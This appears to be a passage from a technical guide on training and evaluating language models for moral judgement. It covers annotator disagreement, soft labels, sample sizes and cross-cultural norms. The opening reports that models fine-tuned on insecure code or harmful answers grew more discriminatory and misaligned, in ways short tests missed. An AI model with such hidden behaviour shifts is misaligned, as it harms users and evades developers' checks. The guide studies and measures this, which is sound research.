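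The average was highest for Ministral-3-14B, at 0.565, and lowest for the two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B (0.079) and Qwen3.8-27B (0.001). This isn't firm evidence that newer models are immune, because the fine-tuning reached attention in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, which may have limited its effect. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect on any model, so the bad answers were responsible for the changes.

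A short test can miss unwanted changes in a model's behaviour. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to eight questions from the original experiment, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. In 68% of pairs of models with identical results on those eight questions, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20.

A dataset that describes broken promises and labels them "breach" probably carries little of this risk, because it is more like the security course than the insecure code. The risk is greater when the training answers themselves do something wrong, such as helping a user deceive a customer, or when many labels approve of harmful acts. In either case, the developer should test the model's behavior on unrelated tasks before and after training, and compare the trained model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts.

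### What agreement with human labels leaves out

Researchers have regularly run only a few of these tests. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence.

| What the evaluation covered | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| A verdict on each case | 68 |
| Agreement with a reference answer | 52 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
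| Quality of the reasons | 27 |
| Whether users can steer the model towards another moral outlook | 13 |
| Whether the verdict is within reasonable bounds | 10 |
| Whether the model can tell that it needs more information | 3 |
| Finding the relevant facts in unfiltered information | 1 |

Their main criticism is that researchers almost always hand the model a case with everything irrelevant already removed. They compare this to doing 99% of the work and then testing the model on the last 1%. The promise cases have the same weakness. "I told Dana I would drive her to her exam" gives the model the commitment in its first few words. An assistant that manages someone's calendar would have to find that commitment among hundreds of messages and notice, without being asked, that a new appointment would break it.

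A developer can build such a test from the existing cases by scattering each case's facts through a long email thread and asking the model to do an ordinary task, such as booking a dentist appointment. If the model books the appointment for the time of the exam without mentioning Dana, it has failed, even if it labels the short version correctly. Some threads should also leave out a necessary fact, such as whether Dana has since found another lift, so that the right response is to ask.

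A correct label also doesn't show that the model chose it for the reason it gives. Nearly half of the papers asked for reasons, but none checked whether those reasons had led to the label. One way to check is to change the fact that the model cites. If it excuses the narrator because of an injured cyclist, and still excuses the narrator when the cyclist is removed from the story, the stated reason didn't decide the label.

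Snoswell and colleagues would go further and stop treating human labels as the truth about most moral questions, because reasonable people disagree on them. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts are within reasonable bounds, consistent and supported by good reasons, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This goes too far for hearsay, or for any prescriptive target with written guidelines, where a label can be plainly wrong. But it is a serious objection to scoring contested cases against a single answer. A model that always gave the majority's answer would get a perfect score, even where 49% of the annotators had chosen another label.

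## When the people who label disagree

Suppose a developer shows ten people the case in which the narrator "might" drive Dana to her exam. Seven answer "no breach" and three answer "breach". A developer with a prescriptive target can settle the case in the guidelines, as described earlier. With a descriptive target, the split is part of what the model should learn, so the training data have to include it.

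### Three ways to record a 70/30 split

A majority label turns the ten answers into one training item, labelled "no breach". The loss, −ln *p*, keeps falling until the model gives that label a probability *p* of 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty, just as it would if all ten people had agreed.

The developer can instead keep one training item per person, so that the case appears seven times with "no breach" and three times with "breach". A soft label stores the same information in one item, with the shares 0.7 and 0.3 as the target. Either way, the average loss is

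*L* = −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

This is the formula given earlier for data with wrong labels, with dissent in place of errors. It is lowest when *p* is 0.7.

| Probability of "no breach" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with all ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The lowest possible loss is 0.61 because people's answers vary, and no model can remove that variation. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) split the loss into two parts in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. One is the entropy of the human answers, which is fixed at 0.61 here. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human shares and is zero when they match.

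Writing a separate training item for each person's label works with any fine-tuning service, because each item is an ordinary question and answer. The items can also include facts about the person, such as age, but the model has to process the same case ten times if ten people labeled it. Soft labels avoid this repetition but require control over the loss function, and they are easiest to use when each answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B".

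Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets, covering politeness, ambiguous photographs and whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels lowered the KL divergence by 32% on average. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the third dataset and didn't change significantly on the other two. The researchers trained only small classifiers on top of frozen models, and none of the tasks involved moral judgment.

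*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of Arabic comments, found that soft labels brought models closer to the annotators on contested cases of sexism but further from them on unanimous ones. The models moved towards the middle of the scale overall and marked more comments as contested than the annotators did.

### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026, first released in 2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on people's choices about who should get a donated kidney. Each of 132 people made 40 choices between two patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers trained the models on 30 choices from each person, or 3,960 in total, and tested them on the other ten. Each choice was a separate training item. In one version people had to pick a patient, and in the other they could also flip a coin.

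The table gives the percentage of people's choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
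| Decision tree, trained only on these choices | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

The best language model did about as well as a decision tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the patients' details. Both may be close to the highest accuracy possible when people disagree. If people split 70/30 on every pair of patients, a model given only the patients' details can't predict more than 70% of individual choices on average.

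Before fine-tuning, none of the models chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. The models also missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people made. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models express indecision but did not fully teach them when people are undecided.

These two percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Suppose that on every pair, one person in five flips a coin, and a model does so equally often. The model would match the population perfectly, yet in 80% of the cases where it flipped a coin, the person would have chosen a patient, and it would miss 80% of people's coin flips. A fairer test would compare the model's share of coin flips on each pair with people's. Dickerson and colleagues also suggest that training a model to match the spread of people's choices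 might work better than training it to predict single answers.

### Dividing the treasure

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, had less success with judgements of fairness. In their scenarios, four pirates divide ten items, each worth a stated amount to the person answering. Depending on the question, that person says whether their share is acceptable or whether they would swap it for another pirate's. The training set had 1,190 answers on 298 scenarios, about four per scenario, and the test set had 310 answers on 74 new ones.

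Before fine-tuning, Microsoft's Phi-4 mostly answered "No" when asked whether a share was acceptable. Afterwards it always answered "Yes", which significantly raised its accuracy on these questions because "Yes" was the most common human answer. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the questions about swapping.

Han and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data. That may be right, but the task also differs from the one in the kidney study. A pair of patients differs in at most three details, whereas judging a share of treasure requires adding up values and comparing bundles. Han and colleagues also report only one set of training settings per model, so other settings might have done less harm.

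Phi-4 may have learned something about the split even though it always answered "Yes". In their main experiments, Han and colleagues had the open models output their most probable answer. If they did the same after fine-tuning, a model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.7 would have answered "Yes" every time. Checking the probabilities would show whether they varied between scenarios.

### An earlier attempt with Reddit dilemmas

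In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models that are now old, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on two datasets. One contained 32,000 stories from the Reddit forum that ETHICS also used. The other contained 10,000 pairs of actions, and crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each pair.

Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the pairs from 0.71–0.74 to 0.68–0.70. A model that always answered 50/50 would have a loss of 0.69, so the fine-tuned models were hardly better. On the stories, fine-tuning lowered Llama's loss from 0.85 to 0.60, but the other two models improved by less than 7%. BERT and RoBERTa, which are even older, still had lower losses than any of the three.

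A model can choose the answer most people chose and still misjudge how much they disagree. One of the pairs compared posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry with a boyfriend over a lack of trust. Of the human annotators, 80% thought the anger was less ethical. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning as a baseline, and it gave that answer a probability of 99.8%. Its loss on this pair was about 1.25, nearly twice what it would have been if it had given each answer a probability of 50%.

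### Why accuracy can hide the failure

Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. In an example from Han and colleagues, three out of four people accept their share. A model that accepts it all four times matches 75% of the individual answers and 100% of the majority answers. In their data, people accepted their share 73% of the time when they could see how the pirates had divided everything and were asked whether the share was acceptable. A model could therefore match about 73% of those answers by always accepting, without reading the scenario.

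Suppose half the cases in a test set are clear, with everyone saying "no breach", and half are contested, with people splitting 70/30. All three models below score 100% against the majority label.

| What the model does | KL divergence, clear cases | KL divergence, contested cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives "no breach" 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Always gives "no breach" 0.70 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 |
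| Gives 0.99 on clear cases and 0.70 on contested ones | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |

The second model has a better average than the first, but it treats every case alike, so it hasn't learned which cases divide people. Entropy correlation can reveal this because it measures whether the model is less certain on the cases where people disagree more.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found the same pattern in real data after fine-tuning a small model on pairs of sentences that 100 people had each judged. Switching from majority labels to soft labels did not significantly raise accuracy (76.9% to 77.8%), but it raised the entropy correlation from 0.49 to 0.64. Label smoothing, which makes every label less certain by a fixed amount and needs no extra annotators, never raised the correlation above 0.49. Soft labels looked worse on a standard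 calibration score, because that score counts the majority answer as the truth and so penalises a model for being 62% confident when 62% of people agree.

A developer should report at least the KL divergence and the entropy correlation alongside accuracy, with separate results for clear and contested cases. The developer should also report, as a baseline, the accuracy a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

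### Reproduce the disagreement, or answer and acknowledge it?

Singh and colleagues argue that when people have good grounds to disagree, a model should match the spread of their answers. They argue that a model that is 60% confident on a 60/40 case is more useful than one that is falsely certain. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for moral advice, since people presumably need it most when the answer is unclear.

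Russo and colleagues took 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, along with 51,776 judgements by its readers. They prompted ten models of the time to judge each dilemma as many times as readers had. The best single models, all from OpenAI, differed from readers by an average of 25 percentage points in how often they called the conduct acceptable. The gap was about 34 points on dilemmas where readers were almost evenly split. On those dilemmas, even the best models often kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable".

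Reproducing the split works well for a social scientist who wants to predict how a population would answer, but less well for an assistant that advises one person at a time. If the assistant drew its answers at random in the same proportions as the labellers' answers, it would tell seven users in ten that the narrator broke no promise and the other three the opposite, and none of them would learn that people disagree. A soft label also records prejudice in the same way as reasonable dissent, which is part of Talat and colleagues' objection to learning ethics from a crowd.

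The alternative is an answer that takes a position and acknowledges the other side. For the case about Dana, it could be: "No breach, because 'might' left the narrator free to stay at home. Some people would say the narrator still owed Dana the lift, since she had turned down another one." Han and colleagues come close to recommending this when they suggest that a model should report which standard of fairness it applied. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a single recommendation can look authoritative and make it harder for people to object. But both groups also want models to represent the range of human views, so neither clearly favors one approach over the other.

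Considered answers may still leave out the reasons that matter to people. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected new labels and reasons for 500 cases based on ETHICS. Models often agreed with the majority label, but weighed considerations such as harm, promise-keeping and whether an excuse was relevant differently from people. In Russo and colleagues' data, the models' ten most common values made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Developers can reduce the problem by asking dissenting annotators for their reasons and using those reasons in the training answers.

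The two approaches can also be combined. A classifier trained on soft labels can estimate that three people in ten would disagree, and the assistant can include that estimate in a considered answer. The annotation form should offer "can't decide" as an option. Otherwise, a 50/50 split could mean either that people hold firm, opposite views or that everyone is unsure and picks at random, and the assistant should describe those situations differently.

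### Cases, judgements and people

When labellers disagree, "the number of examples" could mean the number of cases or the number of judgements. A set of 3,000 judgements could cover 3,000 cases once each or 300 cases ten times each. Spreading the judgements over more cases shows the model more kinds of situation but measures less precisely how people divide on each one.

If a share *q* of the population would give an answer, and *n* randomly chosen people judge the case, the standard error of the measured share is

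√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

For a 70/30 split, the results are as follows.

| Judgements on the case | Standard error | 95% margin of error | Chance that the majority label is the minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | ±40 points | 16% |
| 11 | 14 points | ±27 points | 8% |
| 21 | 10 points | ±20 points | 3% |
| 81 | 5 points | ±10 points | Under 0.1% |

It takes 21 judgements to bring the standard error down to ten percentage points, and about 81 to be 95% sure that the measured share is within ten points of the true one. Halving that margin to five points would take four times as many.

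Few developers can afford 81 judgements per case, but a training set doesn't need that many, because errors in the shares for individual cases partly cancel out across similar cases. Kohli trained models on random subsets of the 100 judgements per case. About ten per case were enough for 87–95% of the improvement in KL divergence, but the entropy correlation needed 20 to 50. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks.

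Each further judgement also adds less than the one before. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how much knowing other annotators' answers helps predict one person's label for the emotion in a conversation. On three datasets, the second extra answer improved the prediction only about a third as much as the first.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to cases likely to divide people and fewer to those with a strong consensus. Its models predicted the amount of disagreement only moderately well, and often underestimated it where people held opposing views. A simpler method is to collect five judgements on every case and add more where those five disagree. This will miss some contested cases, since five people will all give the same answer about 17% of the time on a case that divides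 people 70/30.

Test sets meant to measure disagreement need more judgements per case than training sets. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between two models, using data on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. On every dataset, 1,000 judgements or fewer in total gave reliable comparisons on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten judgements per case. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of this work, recommends adding cases when testing against the majority answer and adding judgements per case when testing the range of opinion. A developer who can collect 3,000 judgements for the promise labels could reasonably collect five for each of 400 training cases and 20 for each of 50 test cases.

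The number of people matters too. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows mathematically that with a fixed number of raters, some error can remain however many examples each provides. Two people making 1,980 kidney choices each would have produced as many training examples as the 132 participants did, but would have revealed very little about how the population divides. Similarly, more judgements from Delphi's annotators would mainly show more precisely what white, educated Americans think.

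## When moral judgements differ between countries and languages

A model that predicts American judgements well may still be wrong about what people in Nigeria or Vietnam think. International surveys show which subjects this affects most. They can also supply training data, because each answer pairs a question with one person's judgement.

### What the surveys measure

In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2017–2021), people in 55 countries rated 19 kinds of conduct, such as divorce, cheating on taxes and a man beating his wife, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). A 2013 Pew Research Center survey asked people in 40 countries to judge eight subjects, including gambling, contraception and drinking alcohol, as morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

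Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, converted both surveys to a scale from −1 to 1 and averaged the answers for each country and subject. In the World Values Survey, countries disagree most about homosexuality and sex before marriage, and they also differ widely on divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. They largely agree that stealing and violence against other people are wrong. Some regions are also very alike, such as Europe and North America, whose average ratings have a correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly).

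The Moral Machine experiment measured choices instead of attitudes. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone, and their decisions varied substantially between cultures. The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries as a survey sample is meant to. A national average also hides disagreement within the country.

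### Turning survey answers into training text

Ramezani and Xu first tested what older models had picked up about these differences from ordinary text. They gave each model pairs of sentences such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities the model gives to the last token of each, the score for the pair is

ln(*p*⁺ / *p*⁻)

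so probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06 give a score of −1.10, which leans towards disapproval. They averaged this over five pairs of phrases, such as "right" and "wrong".

When a sentence named no country, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with the ratings of 234 English speakers, mostly on uncontroversial matters such as not killing people. When the sentence named a country, the correlation with the World Values Survey was only 0.41. Compared with the survey, GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people in poorer and non-Western countries find abortion, suicide, political violence and wife-beating. It underestimated how acceptable people in rich Western countries find homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage.

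They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as follows:

1. Take one person's answer, for example an American who rated stealing 2 out of 10.
2. Replace the number with one of five phrases. A 1 becomes "never justifiable", 2 to 4 "not justifiable", 5 or 6 "somewhat justifiable", 7 to 9 "justifiable" and 10 "always justifiable".
3. Write a sentence: "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable."
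4. Draw 100 answers at random for each combination of country and subject, so that countries with large samples don't dominate.
5. Train the model on these sentences for one pass, as ordinary text.

The World Values Survey had 1,028 combinations of country and subject. Ramezani and Xu held back about a fifth for testing, chosen in three different ways, which left between 81,200 and 82,600 training sentences. The Pew data gave about 24,000. The table shows how closely the model's scores matched the survey averages it hadn't seen. The last column shows how closely its scores matched the English speakers' ratings, a figure that was 0.80 before fine-tuning.

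| Survey | Held back for testing | Before | After | English speakers' ratings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Random combinations | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| World Values Survey | 11 countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| World Values Survey | 4 subjects | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pew | Random combinations | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pew | 8 countries | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Pew | 2 subjects | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

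The results for new countries are less impressive than they look, because a model could ignore the country's name and still achieve a high correlation by learning from the other 44 countries that people generally condemn theft more than divorce. Ramezani and Xu don't report how well such a model would do. But the fine-tuned model did use the name. Its scores varied more between countries on subjects where the countries disagreed more, with a correlation of about 0.89, whereas a model that ignored the name would give every country the same score on a given subject.

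New subjects are harder because the model can't use a typical rating for the subject. The correlation of 0.51 on the World Values Survey is an improvement but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The higher figure for Pew is based on only two subjects, so it could easily have been different with another two.

The model's match with English speakers' ratings worsened in every case. Other countries' norms may have displaced some of what the model had learned from English text, or training on tens of thousands of sentences with the same structure may have damaged the model more generally. Training a copy only on answers from English-speaking countries could help distinguish these explanations. If that copy also matched English speakers less well, other countries' norms would not be the main cause.

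Fine-tuning improved the estimates for every group of countries, but the model remained more accurate for Western countries. Ramezani and Xu warn that the method could reinforce stereotypes, since it teaches the model to associate a country's name with one typical opinion.

### What newer models changed

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, repeated the first part of this work on about 20 models without fine-tuning them. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew. The first figure is above GPT-3's 0.41 but well below the 0.83 that the much smaller GPT-2 reached after training on survey answers. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o gave its ratings directly as numbers. Size alone didn't help much, since a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 scored 0.04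 and −0.04 on the two surveys.

Averaged over all the models, the errors were largest for political violence, suicide and stealing, even though countries agree about stealing. The scale may partly explain this. If people rate stealing at −0.9, a weak model that rates everything near zero will be off by about 0.9, but the same model would look accurate on divorce, which many countries rate near the middle.

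*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that the older models it tested made countries look too similar. Ratings in the World Values Survey had a variance of 0.219, compared with 0.008 for GPT-2 Large's scores. The models also scored most subjects as more acceptable than people do.

Fine-tuning on surveys can create a similar problem within each country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained newer models on 100,000 World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. Each prompt described a respondent in about 60 words, including details such as age, religion and trust in others, and the model had to predict that person's answer. The models were trained on 15 questions and tested on six others.

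The main experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Ziaei measured accuracy and the spread of the predictions, as a percentage of the standard deviation of people's real answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Human spread retained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model, 70 billion parameters | 50.3% | 122% |
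| The same after supervised fine-tuning as an assistant | 51.2% | 59% |
| After further training on preferences | 49.7% | 64% |
| After DPO on survey answers as well | 57.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 52.8% | 58% |
| Always the most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0% |

The base model lost half the spread in its answers when it became an assistant. Survey training then made it more accurate but reduced the spread further. The final model kept 70–87% of the spread in human answers for Western, rich and democratic countries but only 11% for Nigeria, so a social scientist using it to simulate a Nigerian survey would see far more agreement than there is.

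Some of this loss would be expected from any model that always outputs its most probable answer. Ziaei therefore sampled answers at random according to the model's probabilities, but the spread rose only from 50% to 51%. The model gave one answer to each question nearly all the probability, so sampling added little variety. Rewarding a smaller model for matching the distribution of human answers made the loss worse, leaving it with 21% of the spread. Mixing in answers from an unaligned model restored some variety, but the spread for Nigeria still reached only 36%.

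Training did bring the predicted distributions closer to the real ones overall, so it is still somewhat useful for estimating typical opinions. Only three of the 21 questions came from the survey's section on ethical norms, so the losses could be larger or smaller for moral judgements. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between matching a culture and preserving its diversity after supervised fine-tuning on the same survey.

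### What labels from one culture leave out

Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi, which was trained mainly on data from Americans, gave labels that reflected some customs of other countries. It labelled kissing on the cheek as a greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it kept to the American default for eating with the left hand, which it labelled "normal" even when the input named India or Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive.

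Correcting this requires examples where the country changes the label, ideally as contrast pairs. One pair could be eating with the left hand in Ohio and in India, and another could be greeting someone with a kiss in Lyon and in Hanoi.

Culture's effect is harder to judge when a model only has to recognise which value a text appeals to. Chen and colleagues compared prompted models with a BERT model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on American arguments labelled with human values. The test sets contained 503 arguments from the United States, 100 from China, 100 from India and 50 from Africa. Prompted DeepSeek-V3 did best on the Chinese, Indian and African sets.

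The prompted models also beat BERT on the American arguments, so its disadvantage on the foreign ones may not come from American labels. The foreign sets are also small, and a set of 50 arguments can't represent a continent. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), a larger successor with 9,324 arguments, states that its samples don't represent their cultures and are meant for testing whether a classifier works across sources. To measure the effect of culture properly, researchers would need people from each country to label the same arguments.

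### The same question in another language

Developers could not safely assume that older models would apply Chinese norms when someone wrote in Chinese. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, scored actions as good or bad in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. The models' scores differed between languages, but the differences didn't necessarily match those between speakers of the languages.

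Some differences in moral judgements between languages seem to come from a lack of training text. Czech and Arabic scores had a correlation of 0.78 within one multilingual model, but 0.89 between two separate models, each trained on one of the languages. The multilingual model was trained on only 4.4 gigabytes of Czech text and 5.4 of Arabic, compared with 80 and 24 for the separate models. A developer who finds that a model judges differently in Czech should therefore consider whether it simply handles Czech less well.

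Newer models also change their judgements when the language changes. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models in six languages and found that they reasoned mostly from consequences in five of the languages, but from duties in Hindi. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the language of a prompt can steer a model significantly towards a particular country's opinions.

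The language a model reasons in may affect its moral judgements more than the language of the question. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two separately, for instance by having a model reason in Chinese about an English dilemma. Across 13 models, the language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much variation in the judgements as the language of the dilemma. A commercial assistant that translates questions into English internally, or reasons in English by default, could therefore give different verdicts from one that reasons in the user's language.

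Language is a poor guide to country. People in Kenya, Australia and the United States all write in English, and Arabic speakers live in many countries with different customs. If the correct label depends on the country, the input should state the country. If the label doesn't depend on the country, the developer should test the same cases in every language the model will be used in and expect the same labels.

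Translation can change which label a case deserves. In the case about Dana's lift, the label depends on the word "might", and a translator could easily choose a phrase that sounds more like a commitment. Bilingual annotators should confirm that both versions commit the narrator to the same extent before anyone counts a difference as the model's mistake.

### Naming the country or stating the norm

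Adding the country to the prompt is easy and often helps. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of five GPT models whose values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With later versions, naming a nationality brought the answers closer to the survey data for 71–81% of countries, but a Western default remained.

The wording of a prompt can affect the results as much as the country it names. In Ramezani and Xu's tests, GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.41 when sentences began "In [country]", but 0.08 when they began "People in [country] believe". Today's assistants are probably less sensitive, but a developer should still try several wordings before concluding that a model lacks knowledge of a country.

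Naming a country only helps if the model has learned what people there think. For a small group with unusual norms, a developer could train a separate model. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, tested whether models could learn norms that contradict the majority's. They started from Moral Stories, in which each norm comes with one action that follows it and another that breaks it. A program then produced two further versions:

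- In the reversed version, "Fat shaming is mean" becomes "It's good to fat shame", and the labels of the two actions swap.
- In the optional version, it becomes "It's okay to fat shame", and both actions are acceptable.

The models received the norm together with the action. The table shows the accuracy of ALBERT-xxlarge, the best of the seven models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Original norms | Reversed norms |
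|---|---|---|
| Original norms only | 94.2% | 45.5% |
| Reversed norms only | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Original, reversed and optional norms together | 90.8% | 88.1% |

The model learned the reversed norms almost as well as the original ones, so fine-tuning could override whatever it had learned from ordinary text. But a model trained on one set did badly on the other, even though the input stated the norm. It had apparently learned which actions tend to count as good and relied too little on the stated norm. Training on all three sets together largely fixed this but lowered scores by three to five points.

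This favours one model trained on contrasting norms over a separate model for each group, at least where someone can write the norm down. Adding another group's norms might then need only a new sentence in the prompt. However, the evidence comes from artificially reversed norms that no real community holds, such as "It is ambitious to ignore someone after a one-night stand". A real group shares most norms with its neighbours and differs on a few, and that pattern may be easier or harder to learn.

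### Preferences pooled from many countries

Developers also train assistants on people's preferences between replies, which they can collect in several countries, as in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. These datasets make more views available for training, but pooling the answers into a single reward can remove those views.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for how this happens. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving away from where it started. At the optimum, the odds of one reply over another are

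new odds = starting odds × e^(βΔ)

where Δ is the difference in reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 55% of people prefer reply A and 45% prefer B. In the usual statistical model of preferences, that makes Δ equal to ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the model starts at even odds and β is 10, it will choose A 88% of the time. With a β of 30, it will choose A 99.8% of the time. A slight global majority can thus silence nearly half the people who were asked.

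In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues reported that one-sided training also weakens a model's ability to adopt another view when a user asks for it. That ability would reduce the harm done by a strong default. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism. Another concerns uncertainty and includes questions such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open.

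The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of one dimension at a time. The training set had 1,417 questions across six dimensions, an average of about 236 per dimension. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the training set. They did the same on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

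As training continued, the models increasingly failed to give the opposite answer when prompted to. DPO and reinforcement learning had the same effect. In most of these failures, the model also couldn't identify which answer expressed the requested view, so it was not simply refusing. Written answers also got worse, but later than multiple-choice answers did.

Much of the damage was reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama models, which could hardly follow the opposite view, to recognise which answer expressed which view. The models' ability to follow either view rose from near zero to over 90%, and they mostly kept their trained default. The recognition questions resembled the test prompts, so practice with the format may explain part of the recovery.

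These experiments were deliberately one-sided, while commercial training mixes many aims, so the results may not carry over. Still, the remedy is easy enough to adopt as a precaution. A developer who trains a model towards one answer on a culturally contested question can add items that ask which answer a person with the opposite view would give. The evaluation should include both neutral prompts and prompts that request each view.

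The researchers also propose setting a target for how often each view should appear when the prompt doesn't favour one, and penalising the model for departing from it. In preliminary tests on Llama, this brought the mix of views on one dimension closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of a different dimension. The developer still has to choose the target.

### How the examples multiply

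Suppose a developer has 20 categories, wants 50 cases for each, and plans to serve 40 countries. Labelling every case separately for each country requires labelling 20 × 50 × 40 = 40,000 items, or collecting 200,000 judgements if five people judge each item.

Much of this effort would go into confirming that people everywhere condemn the same acts. The developer could first pilot five cases per category in every country, which takes 20 × 5 × 40 = 4,000 items. If the countries agree on 15 of the 20 categories, one shared set of labels can cover the remaining 45 cases in each of those, and only the other five categories need separate labels. If the 40 countries also fall into eight groups with similar views, each group can share labels for those five.

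| Plan | Calculation | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Everything separately | 20 × 50 × 40 | 40,000 |
| Pilot, then share 15 categories | 4,000 + 15 × 45 + 5 × 45 × 40 | 13,675 |
| The same, with eight groups of countries | 4,000 + 15 × 45 + 5 × 45 × 8 | 6,475 |

The last plan needs about a sixth of the labels. Ramezani and Xu's results give some support for sharing between countries, since their model did nearly as well on countries it hadn't seen (0.76) as on random combinations (0.83). It did much worse on new subjects from the World Values Survey. With a limited budget, it therefore seems better to cover every category in a few varied countries than a few categories in every country.

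The pilot may miss disagreements that make sharing risky. People can agree that breaking promises is wrong and still disagree about whether a duty to one's parents excuses it. If two countries differ on one case in ten, a pilot of five cases will miss the difference 59% of the time. The pilot should therefore use the cases most likely to divide people, such as those involving family, religion or authority, and leave out clear-cut breaches.

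### Whose norms should a general assistant follow?

Even with labels from 40 countries, developers still have to decide which labels an assistant should follow when it knows nothing about the user. ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes how AI companies have sought advice from religious leaders and philosophers. Anthropic has met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican.

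The companies argue that they shouldn't decide such matters alone. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican in May that "these are not questions a lab can answer," arguing that religious traditions have considered them for millennia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral view. Meghan Sullivan, a University of Notre Dame philosopher who attended one of Anthropic's meetings, was impressed by how seriously the company engaged with religion.

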